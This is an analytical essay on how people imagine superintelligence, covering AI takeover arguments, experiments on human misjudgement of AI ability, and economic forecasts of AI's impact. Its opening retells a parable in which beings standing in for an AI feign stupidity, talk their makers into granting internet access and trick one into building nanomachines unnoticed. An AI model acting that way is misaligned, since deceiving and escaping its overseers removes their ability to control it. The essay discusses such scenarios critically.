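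Over the following millennia, people realise that they live in a simulation and that its makers, slow creatures with tentacles, are trying to teach them the word for "rock". They pretend to be stupid, talk the creatures into giving them internet access, and read the creatures' physics papers. Then they trick one of the creatures into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. All this takes half a billion years for the people but only three days for the creatures, who never suspect anything.

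In this story, people play the part of the AI. Yudkowsky explains in *My Childhood Role Model* that he didn't use a machine because readers would have asked how it knew what a picture was, and would have assumed it didn't know because nobody had told it. When the characters are human, readers apply their own ingenuity to the problem.

His moral is that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. If an important insight takes five minutes, he calculates, a person who is awake for 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month. (The insight may take five minutes, but the work that makes it possible usually takes much longer.)

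The story helps readers question the assumption that a machine in a box can know only what people tell it, but it has obvious problems as evidence. Yudkowsky chose what was in the grids and decided that the scientists' theory would be right. The characters also live through half a billion years in the creatures' three days, which makes them about 60 billion times faster. He and Soares estimate a speedup of 10,000 times for a mind on existing chips. At that speed, a machine watching video at 30 frames a second would have five and a half minutes for each frame instead of ten years. A million copies could do about ten years of combined work per frame, but in the story a whole civilisation thinks for ten years. The characters also learn a great deal from the creatures' own experiments before they build anything.

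Yudkowsky cautions that when someone imagines what a superintelligence would say, "it is only your own mind talking".

### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message* also claims that, in our own world, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, although it might still think Newton's theory more likely. Yudkowsky adds that a single frame might be enough if it showed how a blade of grass bends.

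A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined this claim in 2023. He interprets it to mean that the pictures would give the machine a good reason to take Einstein's theory seriously, so merely writing down the equations while playing with mathematics would not count.

He agrees that the machine would learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the patches near its centre shift further than those at its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can reveal acceleration. After that, each new frame of the same fall adds little new information, however sharp the picture.

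The first problem is that the gravity between two apples is too weak for its effect to be seen. In Newton's theory all masses attract one another, but if two 100-gram apples fall side by side, half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In half a second, that would move each apple by about a thirtieth of the width of an atom. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is more than ten times too small, but this doesn't affect his argument.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To measure such a force in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

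To explain the fall by attraction, the machine would have to suppose that an invisible object lay below the picture, about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. Simpler explanations would be that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is inside an accelerating spaceship. The grass wouldn't help much, because the machine wouldn't know how heavy or stiff it was.

General relativity is harder still to detect. Early support for it came from Mercury's orbit, which shifts about a hundredth of a degree more per century than Newton's theory predicts, and from starlight that the Sun bends by about one two-thousandth of a degree. Neither effect shows up in a video of an apple. titotal also reveals that his example pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that doesn't include either theory of gravity, so a machine that confidently deduced general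 relativity from them would have been wrong about the simulated world they came from.

His spaceship example is closer to Einstein's reasoning than he allows, though. Einstein developed general relativity partly from the idea that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration, and apples falling at the same rate are an example of this. So the video does contain a hint of the theory. But the theory also depends on how light behaves, and a webcam shows nothing useful about that.

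AIXI's preference for simple theories gives a sense of how little the hint would help. If general relativity took 100 bits more to write down than a rule that things fall with constant acceleration, AIXI would start out treating it as about 10³⁰ times less likely, and three frames that fit both theories wouldn't change that ratio. As Yudkowsky says, a superintelligence might well have general relativity on its list of theories, but the list would also include a vast number of wrong ones.

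titotal wins the argument about what the frames could support. He also accepts that an AI could work out the laws of physics much faster than people did if it had the same experimental results, and that a real system would have far more to go on than a couple of pictures. A long list of theories might help it choose the experiments that would tell them apart.

### Do people imagine too much?

Vinding suggests two reasons people might too readily believe that a single AI system will improve itself and take over the world. First, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that our ancestors lived in fairly equal groups and banded together against anyone who tried to dominate them. People may therefore be quick to see a would-be tyrant. Second, Henrich says that Westerners in particular give individuals too much credit for inventions and historical change. Someone with this habit will naturally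 picture one brilliant machine inventing its way to power, and pay less attention to institutions and to large numbers of ordinary systems.

Vinding says these biases are a reason to re-examine such a takeover more sceptically, not to dismiss it. That seems right, since people who are too quick to suspect tyrants can still face a real one. He also offers no direct evidence that the biases affect beliefs about AI. One test would be whether people in less individualistic societies find the single-machine story less plausible. His point about individuals has less force against Karnofsky's scenario, in which hundreds of millions of copies win through their numbers.

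In a ruder, funnier talk, Cegłowski argues that a much smarter mind may be unable to control a simpler one and may not want to. He asks how Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, would get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Einstein was stronger, but he might not have managed it either. Cegłowski also cites the Australian soldiers who tried to reduce the number of emus on farmland with machine guns in 1932 and failed. As an example of a mind that lacks ambition, he describes a very clever roommate who preferred lying around.

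These examples are weaker evidence against the power of a superhuman AI than they seem. Hawking could have asked someone to put the cat in the carrier, much as Karnofsky imagines AI systems persuading or paying people to act for them. The emus won against the machine guns, but farmers later claimed more than 50,000 emu bounties in six months. The stories do show that a cleverer creature can fail on a particular day with particular tools, which matters if a system gets only one attempt. The roommate example is a fair warning against assuming a system's motives, as is Yudkowsky's cheesecake example.

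Cegłowski also says that people can distrust an idea without refuting it. If visitors in strange robes announce that a UFO is on its way, most people don't need to find the error in their reasoning to doubt them. He thinks belief in superintelligence resembles a religion and appeals to clever people's sense of their own importance. This may explain why some people hold the belief, but it is weak evidence that they are wrong, because plenty of sound ideas have had odd or self-important supporters.

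His complaint about vague definitions is more serious. If a superintelligence is defined simply as being better than people at everything, supporters of the idea can answer any obstacle by saying that it would find a way round, and no experiment run today could count against them. A commenter in *Superintelligence*, an online discussion ten years after Bostrom's book came out, similarly complains of people who define a concept and then assume that it exists. Another replies that omnipotence is impossible, but that nothing seems to prevent a computer from matching a room containing the top expert in every field.

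The second commenter has the better approach, because we can discuss what a room full of experts could do. Genewein and colleagues' paper does the same on a larger scale, with a threshold that requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. That many experts could surely design a new passenger aircraft in that time, so a system that met the definition could too. Nobody knows whether they could cure ageing. We can infer some of what a superintelligence could do from the definition, but it leaves open nearly all the feats that people argue about most.

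### Why neither theorems nor trends can settle it

Genewein and colleagues ask whether a superintelligence could cure every kind of disease, unlock fusion power or unify general relativity with quantum mechanics. They say nobody can answer these questions today. Neither theory nor extrapolation is enough to settle them.

Genewein and colleagues, like Branwen, point out that theorems about hard problems mostly rule out perfect solutions, which people rarely need. In the 1990s, for example, computer scientists proved that even simplified versions of protein folding are NP-hard, but AlphaFold later predicted the shapes of real proteins very well.

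A theorem could rule out a feat in practice only by showing that even a good approximation would take too much computation. There are results like this for some logic puzzles, but none for ageing or fusion. Physical limits don't rule out such feats either, because no one knows how to work out from the speed of light or the minimum energy of a computation whether a disease can be cured.

It may even be impossible to work out in advance how good an approximation can be. Genewein and colleagues explain this with data compression. If the shortest program that reproduces a file exactly is 1,000 bits long, a 500-bit program might produce something almost identical to the file or something useless. No general method can tell you which, so you have to run the shorter programs and look. Compressing data well is closely related to predicting it well, so Genewein and colleagues think the same problem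 applies to AI. Someone who wants to know whether a rough model of the body is good enough for designing a drug against ageing may have to build the model and try it.

Extrapolating trends works better over short distances. Researchers have fitted curves to the performance of smaller AI models and used them to predict, often accurately, how well much larger models in the same family would perform. They can also combine many tests into one scale and extrapolate scores on it. But these methods predict scores on tests like the ones people already have. For a task like curing ageing, there is no series of past scores to extrapolate from. Designing a practical test of general ability far above the human level is also an unsolved problem.

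Over longer periods, small errors in the estimated growth rates make a huge difference. AI may multiply the amount of research each year, while each new discovery takes more research than the last. Suppose research effort grows tenfold a year. If the effort needed for a given amount of progress grows eightfold a year, progress will be about nine times faster after a decade, but if it grows twelvefold, progress will slow to about a sixth of its original pace. Genewein and colleagues say that the difference between two such rates is hard to measure early on, and that the rates may change.

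They recommend relying mainly on measurement, supported by theory. In particular, they want to know how much groups of AI agents improve with more computing power, because a superintelligence may turn out to be such a group. With this approach, people may learn whether a particular feat is possible only shortly before a system achieves it.

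## Do people judge machines by what is hard for people?

Researchers can test how well people predict what existing AI systems will do, though not whether people picture a superintelligence correctly. Several teams have looked for human projection, the habit of judging a machine by what is hard for people.

### School mathematics

The most detailed study is *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025). It used 414 multiple-choice questions from an international mathematics test for schools, ranging from fourth grade (about age ten) to high school. The researchers paid adults to answer the questions online and defined a question's human difficulty as the percentage who got it wrong. On average, about 41 people answered each question. Difficulty ranged from 0% to 92%.

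They then gave the same questions to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but how hard people found a question barely predicted whether ChatGPT would get it right. It got about a fifth of the questions wrong at every difficulty level, including some that nearly every adult got right.

Next, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's performance, and a separate group of 222 predicted a randomly chosen person's. Each participant tried ten questions, estimated the chance that ChatGPT or the person had answered each one correctly, and could earn 10 cents per estimate. For every 10 percentage points harder a question was for people, the estimates fell by about 6.6 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, but its real success rate was around 80%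 on both.

Participants seem to have pictured ChatGPT as a person who is good at mathematics, so the smaller slope for ChatGPT doesn't necessarily mean that they projected only weakly. Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people's scores, estimates of those scores fell by 3.5 points for every 10 points of difficulty, almost the same as the estimates for ChatGPT.

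*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people make a similar mistake with simple tasks, where they overestimate the benefits of AI. One of its tasks was to name an Olympic medallist, which many people could do faster than they could type the question.

### One easy mistake

Projection also affects what people conclude from a single answer. Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to be strong or weak, and expects it to perform like a strong or weak student. A strong student gets 98% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80% and 10%. The observer sees one answer and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence.

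| What the observer sees | Chance that the system is strong | Expected score on hard questions | Expected score on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% | 89% |
| One failure on an easy question | 9% | 15% | 82% |
| One success on a hard question | 88% | 63% | 96% |

When the observer sees the system get an easy question wrong, they expect it to fail hard ones, because strong students rarely make such mistakes. When they see it get a hard question right, they expect it to do well on other hard questions and are almost certain it can do easy ones. But if the system is like ChatGPT in the study, it gets about 80% of both kinds right. The observer calculates correctly in both cases but is wrong to judge the system as if it were a student.

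Dreyfuss and Raux describe the strength of projection with a number λ between 0 and 1:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

When λ is 1, people judge the AI entirely by what is hard for people. When it is 0, they don't project at all.

To test the effect of a single answer, Dreyfuss and Raux asked roughly 800 participants how likely it was that ChatGPT had solved a particular hard question. They then told participants how it had done on a different question and asked again. By their estimates, a success raised expectations by about 13 points more if the question was one of the hardest than if it was one of the easiest. A failure lowered expectations by about 5 points more if the question was easy. Projection predicts the direction of both effects, but the effect of a mistake on an easy question is much smaller than in the example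 with students.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

Someone who thinks of ability as a single quantity will expect whoever is better at hard questions to be better at easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether this leads to bad decisions even after plenty of experience. Participants gave 60 questions, one at a time, to either a person or an AI system, and saw each result. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard questions, while people succeeded 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones. Participants then chose who would answer ten more questions of each kind. The best choice was a person for the easy questions and the AI for the hard ones.

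One group used "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other used the same AI, presented as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice was also less common in the Morgan group, at 55% compared with 73%. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that making an AI seem human encourages projection.

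These percentages come from only 117 people. Raux (2024), in *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, had registered a plan for 300 to 320 participants and predicted both effects, but expected the second to be weaker. The first sample of 309 people showed the effect on choosing the AI for everything but no increase in best choices. Dreyfuss and Raux thought these participants had misjudged which questions were hard for people, so they ran the experiment again with the questions labelled "grade school" and "high school". Their explanation is plausible, but the result on best choices needs a larger test.

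They also ran an experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that parents use on the website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer that staff have already checked, but sometimes it picks the wrong one. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, and Dewey explains where to install the seat or recommends a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person might make the first mistake and would hardly ever make the second.

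Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers from Dewey followed by two useless ones. In the useless answers, about half of the participants saw mistakes that a person might make, and the rest saw odd mistakes. The odd mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the human-like ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Participants could then choose a link to Dewey or to a list of parenting articles. Among those who had seen odd mistakes, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15 people) used it, but these numbers are so small that the difference is weak evidence.

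Projection can be reasonable, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim otherwise. A person who knows little about an AI system has to start with some guess, and it is natural to base that guess on human performance. This works well whenever the system's strengths resemble people's. ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and a current one would probably get nearly all of these school questions right, leaving little for people to misjudge. Newer systems are still uneven, so researchers could repeat the experiment with tasks that these systems often fail.

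### From one answer to the next

Anyone who tests an AI system on a few questions has to guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses about questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate.

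For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's expectations for the other. Vafa and colleagues estimate that a wrong answer has a 46% chance of changing someone's expectation for another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. In one of their examples, a correct answer to a basic question about colour would probably not change anyone's view of whether the model could solve a hard chemistry problem, but a wrong answer might. This fits the finding that people learn a lot from mistakes on easy questions.

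Guesses like these can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus, but not basic calculus. The second model is more capable, but a user who has seen it solve advanced problems will naturally trust it with basic calculus too. If she gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it will get a third of them wrong. A user who knows that the first model can do only arithmetic, and uses it only for that, will get no wrong answers.

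To see whether this happens in practice, Vafa and colleagues compared the performance of eight real models with the guesses that people would make about them. They scored each guess as

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's estimate of the chance of a correct answer, and α is how many right answers it takes to make up for one wrong one. A user who relies on a model only when she is at least 99% sure has an α of 99. Vafa and colleagues then rescaled the averages to between 0 and 1.

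When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4, the most capable model, scored highest at 0.569, and a small model called Alpaca scored lowest at 0.466. When one mistake cancelled 99 successes, GPT-4 scored lowest at 0.379 and Alpaca scored highest at 0.392. So the largest models did worse when mistakes were heavily penalized, but only by about a hundredth of the scale. Under that penalty, the score mostly measures how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. A score of 0.38 means people give the model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, and this was about the same for all eight models.

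The guesses in this comparison also came from a small language model that Vafa and colleagues trained to imitate their participants, not from people who had used GPT-4. Each participant saw only one answer before updating their guess, whereas a regular user sees hundreds and may learn what a system is bad at.

### Mistakes with a pattern

If people strongly project human difficulty onto AI systems, mistakes on easy tasks should put them off a system more than mistakes on hard tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults. Participants saw the results of an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complicated. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves,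 with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

People bid an average of 27 cents after seeing the tool make one mistake, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. But which diagrams the tool got wrong made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after mistakes on easy diagrams and 25 cents after mistakes on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In a questionnaire, participants' expectations of AI did fall slightly more after mistakes on easy diagrams. People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five mistakes on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones, but Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

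This result contradicts Dreyfuss and Raux less than it might seem to. In their experiment, a mistake on an easy task lowered people's expectations by about 5 percentage points more than a mistake on a hard one. With a 50-cent reward, 5 points are worth 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues planned their sample to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so they might have missed a difference of 2.5 cents.

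The tool's mistakes also followed a simple pattern that participants could learn. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind if an AI system is unlike a person, as long as they can tell where it will fail. For example, people trust a calculator even though it can't hold a conversation.

People have more trouble when they can't see the pattern. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) had 119 students in Zurich try to land a spaceship on the Moon in a video game. The students then watched the first half to three-quarters of recorded landings and predicted whether each would succeed. An AI system had flown half of the recorded landings and a person the other half, and the two succeeded equally often.

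The students guessed correctly about 67% of the time for the person and 58% for the AI. Since 60% of the landings succeeded, they would have done slightly better on the AI by guessing "success" every time. They thought they had done about equally well on both.

The reason was probably how the AI flew. It usually took the ship outside the landing area and then slid it along the ground into place, while people tried to steady it above the target before coming down. Students who didn't know who was flying had the same difficulty, so attitudes towards AI don't explain the gap. Being good at the game didn't help, though better players were more confident in their predictions. The students never found out which of their predictions were right, and with feedback they might have learned to recognise the AI's strange approach as a good one.

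### Underestimating growth

People can also misjudge how quickly a system will improve. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series that grew by a constant factor. The guesses were far too low, and often two-thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of the correct value. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, for example, each number is about 2.7 times the one before. The number five steps after 148 is therefore about 22,000, and a guess of 2,000 would be less than a tenth of that. Explaining exponential growth didn't improve the participants' guesses.

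*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), by the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, reports a similar bias in personal finance. People tend to underestimate the interest rate on a loan when they know only the repayments. Someone who borrows $1,000 and pays back $100 a month for a year might think the interest rate is 20%, but the annual rate is about 35%. Much of that gap comes from forgetting that the debt shrinks with each payment, so the mistake isn't purely about growth. Households with a stronger bias also borrowed more and saved less.

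The same habit could make people underestimate AI. Suppose the effective computing power behind AI systems rises from 1 unit to 10 in a year. Someone who expects it to rise by another 9 units each year will predict 28 units by the end of the third year. If computing power keeps growing tenfold a year, it will reach 1,000.

But the bias affects intuitive guesses, and forecasters can avoid it by doing the multiplication. It leads to underestimates only if the growth continues, and experiments on number series can't show whether it will. A system's abilities also don't increase in proportion to its computing power, so someone who underestimates the growth in computing power might still overestimate what the next system can do.

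### Tasks that nobody can do

In the experiments on human projection, people both overestimated and underestimated AI systems, but all the systems tested were near or below human level. Applying the results to a vastly superhuman system is an inference that calls for caution.

Human difficulty stops being a useful measure for tasks that nobody can do. Curing ageing and predicting whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year would both have a difficulty of 100% on Dreyfuss and Raux's measure, because everyone who tries them fails. A superintelligence might cure ageing, but it almost certainly couldn't predict the rain. Dreyfuss and Raux say that their model is meant for the easier part of the range, and that tasks at which even very able people always fail would need different assumptions.

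The participants were judging school mathematics, where they knew that somebody had an answer. Extending the line through their estimates to a question that everyone gets wrong still gives ChatGPT about a 54% chance, but they might have been much more doubtful about a problem that no scientist had solved.

Projection could also lead people to expect too little or too much of a superintelligence. Someone might assume that no machine could cure a disease that the best doctors have failed to cure. Someone else might see a machine prove a famous theorem and conclude that it could develop a new drug in a week, although the length of the trials would still depend on how fast patients recover. We can't tell from these experiments which mistake would be more common.

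A system that outperformed experts in virtually every field would presumably make few mistakes on easy tasks, so people would have less reason to dismiss it than they had with ChatGPT. But they would find it harder to correct their expectations. The researchers in these experiments could always check whether the system had succeeded, which is much harder to do for advice on economic policy, for example.

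## Do predictions of AI's impact assume it will do what people do now?

Economists usually forecast AI's effects with a task-based model, which divides the economy into the tasks people do now and estimates how many of them AI can do or make cheaper. The forecasts range from a gain of less than 1% over ten years to an economy that doubles every two or three years. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how capable AI will be and what would still limit it.

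### Acemoglu's multiplication

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, relies on Hulten's theorem. It says that when one part of an economy becomes slightly cheaper to run, the whole economy gains by that part's share of spending times the saving. For example, if a family spends 5% of its income on electricity and the price falls by 20%, the family is about 1% better off. For AI, this becomes

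productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could help with 19.9% of the work in the US economy. He assumes that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Early experiments suggested that chatbots save about 27% of labour costs. Labour is a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade.

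He then lowers the figure to 0.53% because the early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn. Other tasks depend more on context and have no objective measure of success for a system to learn from.

Acemoglu bases the saving on the AI of about 2023 and the share of tasks on a list of what people already do. A task that nobody does yet has no share of current spending, so it adds nothing to the result. He discusses new tasks separately, but he is mostly concerned that some could be harmful, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation.

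Hulten's theorem is also reliable only for small changes. If electricity became almost free, the family might buy an air conditioner, and its old bill would be a poor guide to what it had gained.

Other economists get much larger results from similar arithmetic. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of Acemoglu's inputs and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure (cited in Jones and Tonetti, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, 2026). *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) assumes that AI models will keep improving as they have, and multiplies 19.9% of tasks by a productivity effect of 175.1% and a labour share of 57%. The result is a gain of about 20% over ten years, thirty times Acemoglu's estimate.

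Better models account for only part of that difference. They make the productivity effect about 6.5 times as large, but the calculation also omits the step in which only 23% of the tasks are worth automating, which makes the result another 4.3 times as large. The 175% can't be a cost saving either, because a cost can't fall by more than 100%. If it means that a worker gets 2.75 times as much done, the labour cost of each piece of work falls by 64%. Using 64% would make the gain about 7%, and restoring Acemoglu's 23% would bring it under 2%.

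*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the broader criticism that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. For instance, if AI led more fields to do research that relies heavily on computing, that alone might double the rate of productivity growth. The criticism is fair if his estimate is taken as a forecast for a much more capable system, but the estimate is more reasonable if it covers only what the chatbots of 2023 would do to the work of 2023.

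### Work that wasn't on the list

Research by the economist David Autor and his co-authors found that about 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) uses this figure to argue that most economic value comes from doing new things. A forecaster in 1940 who listed every job and asked which ones machines could take over would have missed most of the work people do today.

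The more broadly a list describes tasks, the less it leaves out. Jones and Tonetti, two economists at Stanford, keep the number of tasks in their model fixed and treat inventions as new ways of doing existing tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. This approach works well for farming but is less natural for something like running a social network, which had no obvious counterpart in 1940.

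The economic historian Paul David found that a new technology can disappoint for decades because people use it to do the old work in the old way. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, and they gained little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter buildings. This reorganisation took nearly half a century from the invention of the electric dynamo in the 1870s, according to DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*.

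A factory owner in 1890 who valued the electric motor by comparing it with his steam engine would have been roughly right about the next ten years but badly wrong about the next forty. A superintelligence could presumably have designed the new factory in an afternoon, but the owner would still have had to pay for it and would have had good reason to wait until the old building wore out.

Erik Brynjolfsson, another Stanford economist, asks readers to imagine that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had built machines that did every job in Greece 3,500 years ago, including herding sheep, making pots, repairing carts and bleeding the sick. The Greeks could have lived at leisure, but their health and standard of living would have been nowhere near ours, because clay pots provide only so much value, even if they are free. In his modern example, Jeff Bezos would have cut costs a bit by putting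 robot cashiers in existing bookshops, but Amazon instead changed how people find and buy books.

The Greek example assumes that the machines did only the work on the list. If they could also invent, they might have moved on from bloodletting to antibiotics. So the example is a good argument against valuing a superintelligence by the jobs it could take over, but it doesn't show that automation itself has little potential. Brynjolfsson's own concern is workers' bargaining power. He calls it a trap to aim for machines that imitate people, because workers who are easy to replace lose that power, and he prefers machines that help people do new things. His preference assumes that the machine still benefits from a human partner, which a vastly superhuman one may not.

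Brynjolfsson points out that machines already do things no person could do, such as detecting X-rays, etching millions of transistors onto a piece of silicon and searching billions of web pages for the most relevant one. He thinks it is often easier to build a machine that is superhuman at something new than one that matches ordinary people at what they do every day.

Another use is research on demand. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and programs will cut the cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 million today would cost about a dollar in ten years. They imagine almost anyone spending a few dollars to launch something like the recent AI search that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. They add that the savings may be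 smaller in contests such as computer security, where attackers and defenders would both respond to lower prices by using more AI.

Because AI systems can be copied, an employer could also fill every post with the best worker it had found. Erdil and Besiroglu note in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that anyone who hires people has to accept a wide range of conscientiousness, intelligence and skill.

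Acemoglu's formula gives almost no weight to the new parts of such uses, because people spend almost nothing on them now. But those parts are not necessarily worth much. Repairing a thousand security flaws would help many people, while a million extra mathematical proofs might go unread.

### If machines could do all the work

In a review written at the research organisation Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu consider what would happen if AI could replace human labour across most or all of the economy. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output is more than 30% above its previous peak, a pace that would double the economy in less than three years. They give about even odds that widespread automation will happen this century and lead to explosive growth, but warn against putting much confidence in that number.

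Their main argument is that investment could increase the supply of labour. Today a company can build a second factory, but it can't create more workers to run it. If AI systems could do the work, part of each year's output could pay for more AI systems, which would raise the next year's output.

Even without any new technology, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate, growth would pass 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

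Here, s is the share of output that the economy invests. They use 2023 chip prices and Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second would match a human brain, and calculate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000. At that cost, the economy would have to invest at least 20% of its output, which is normal for a rich country.

But if matching a brain takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is also within Carlsmith's range, the cost rises to $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The calculation is therefore mostly inconclusive at 2023 prices. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the price of a given amount of computing halves about every two and a half years, which would make it 16 times cheaper after a decade. They leave out the cost of the robots that much of the work would need.

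Research makes growth even faster in these models. If the number of AI workers and machines doubles, the economy can do twice as much of everything, so output doubles. It can also do twice as much research, which eventually raises productivity by about 25%, according to the estimate used in the models. Doubling the inputs therefore multiplies output by 2.5 in the long run, and the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger.

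Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a simulation that anyone can run online. The first part converts spending on chips and research into computing power. The second converts computing power into the share of tasks AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them. The third calculates output, some of which is reinvested in AI. Users can change how much the tasks depend on one another and whether people who lose their jobs move to the remaining tasks or stop working.

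Epoch AI acknowledges that its simulation keeps the list of tasks fixed, uses a single constant for how well AI's work can substitute for people's, and assumes that technology outside AI doesn't improve. Models of this type often predict that growth will level off once machines do everything, and Epoch AI says that adding research in other fields would test that prediction.

So even a forecast of explosive growth can assume that AI will do what people do now. In these models, a digital worker does a job that people already do, and more powerful AI mostly means more digital workers. That describes a collective superintelligence much better than one that does things no person can do. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves name the economic value of superhuman abilities as one of the main uncertainties.

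### One task that machines can't do

In 2018 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that AI that automates research could make economic growth accelerate without limit, but that growth could also stay modest, even with nearly everything automated, if a few essential tasks remained hard to improve. Charles Jones calls these tasks weak links. One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made some rubber seals brittle. The seals' failure would have destroyed the shuttle even if every other part had been perfect.

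Computers offer some evidence for this view. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Somebody still has to decide what to calculate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Those inventions may have been needed to keep growth at 2%.

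To see how one task can hold back the rest, imagine an economy with ten equally important tasks, each done by one worker who produces one unit. Machines learn to do nine of them, but people must still do the tenth, which is helping frail patients through the night. Economists often calculate total output as

output = (average of yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is close to 0, the scarcest task limits output. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If σ is 0.5 and machines do 100 times as much of each of the nine tasks, output is 10 / (9/100 + 1), or about 9.2 times what it was. Amdahl's law gives the same result when 90% of the work goes 100 times faster.

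| Change | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do nine tasks 100 times as well | 9.2 times | 2.7 times |
| Machines do nine tasks infinitely well | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| The same, and all ten people now do the tenth task | 100 times | 27 times |

Going from a hundredfold improvement to an infinite one adds almost nothing. What the other nine workers do next matters far more.

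This explains much of the apparent contradiction between the two camps. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output could rise a hundredfold with 10% of tasks still unautomated, which is the third row with σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti's simplest examples don't move workers into the remaining tasks, as in the second row, and they prefer σ = 0.3. They find that infinitely good software would raise GDP by only about 2% if σ is 0.5, because software is about 2% of the economy. If AI did all cognitive work infinitely well, and that work is a third of the economy, GDP would rise by about 19% with σ = 0.3 (they give 18%). It would rise by 50% with σ = 0.5 and more than triple with σ = 0.75.

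Some of the displaced workers would eventually find other work, but not every accountant could become a night nurse, and ten nurses for each patient would not be ten times as good as one. The true figure probably lies between the second and third rows.

The right value of σ is uncertain too. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87, but these are for substitution between labour and capital, such as machines and buildings. Jones and Tonetti point out that this differs from substitution between tasks once machines can take over new tasks. A firm that buys a robot to replace a welder has replaced labour with capital, but it still needs the welding. Estimates for labour and capital may therefore make tasks look easier to do without than they are.

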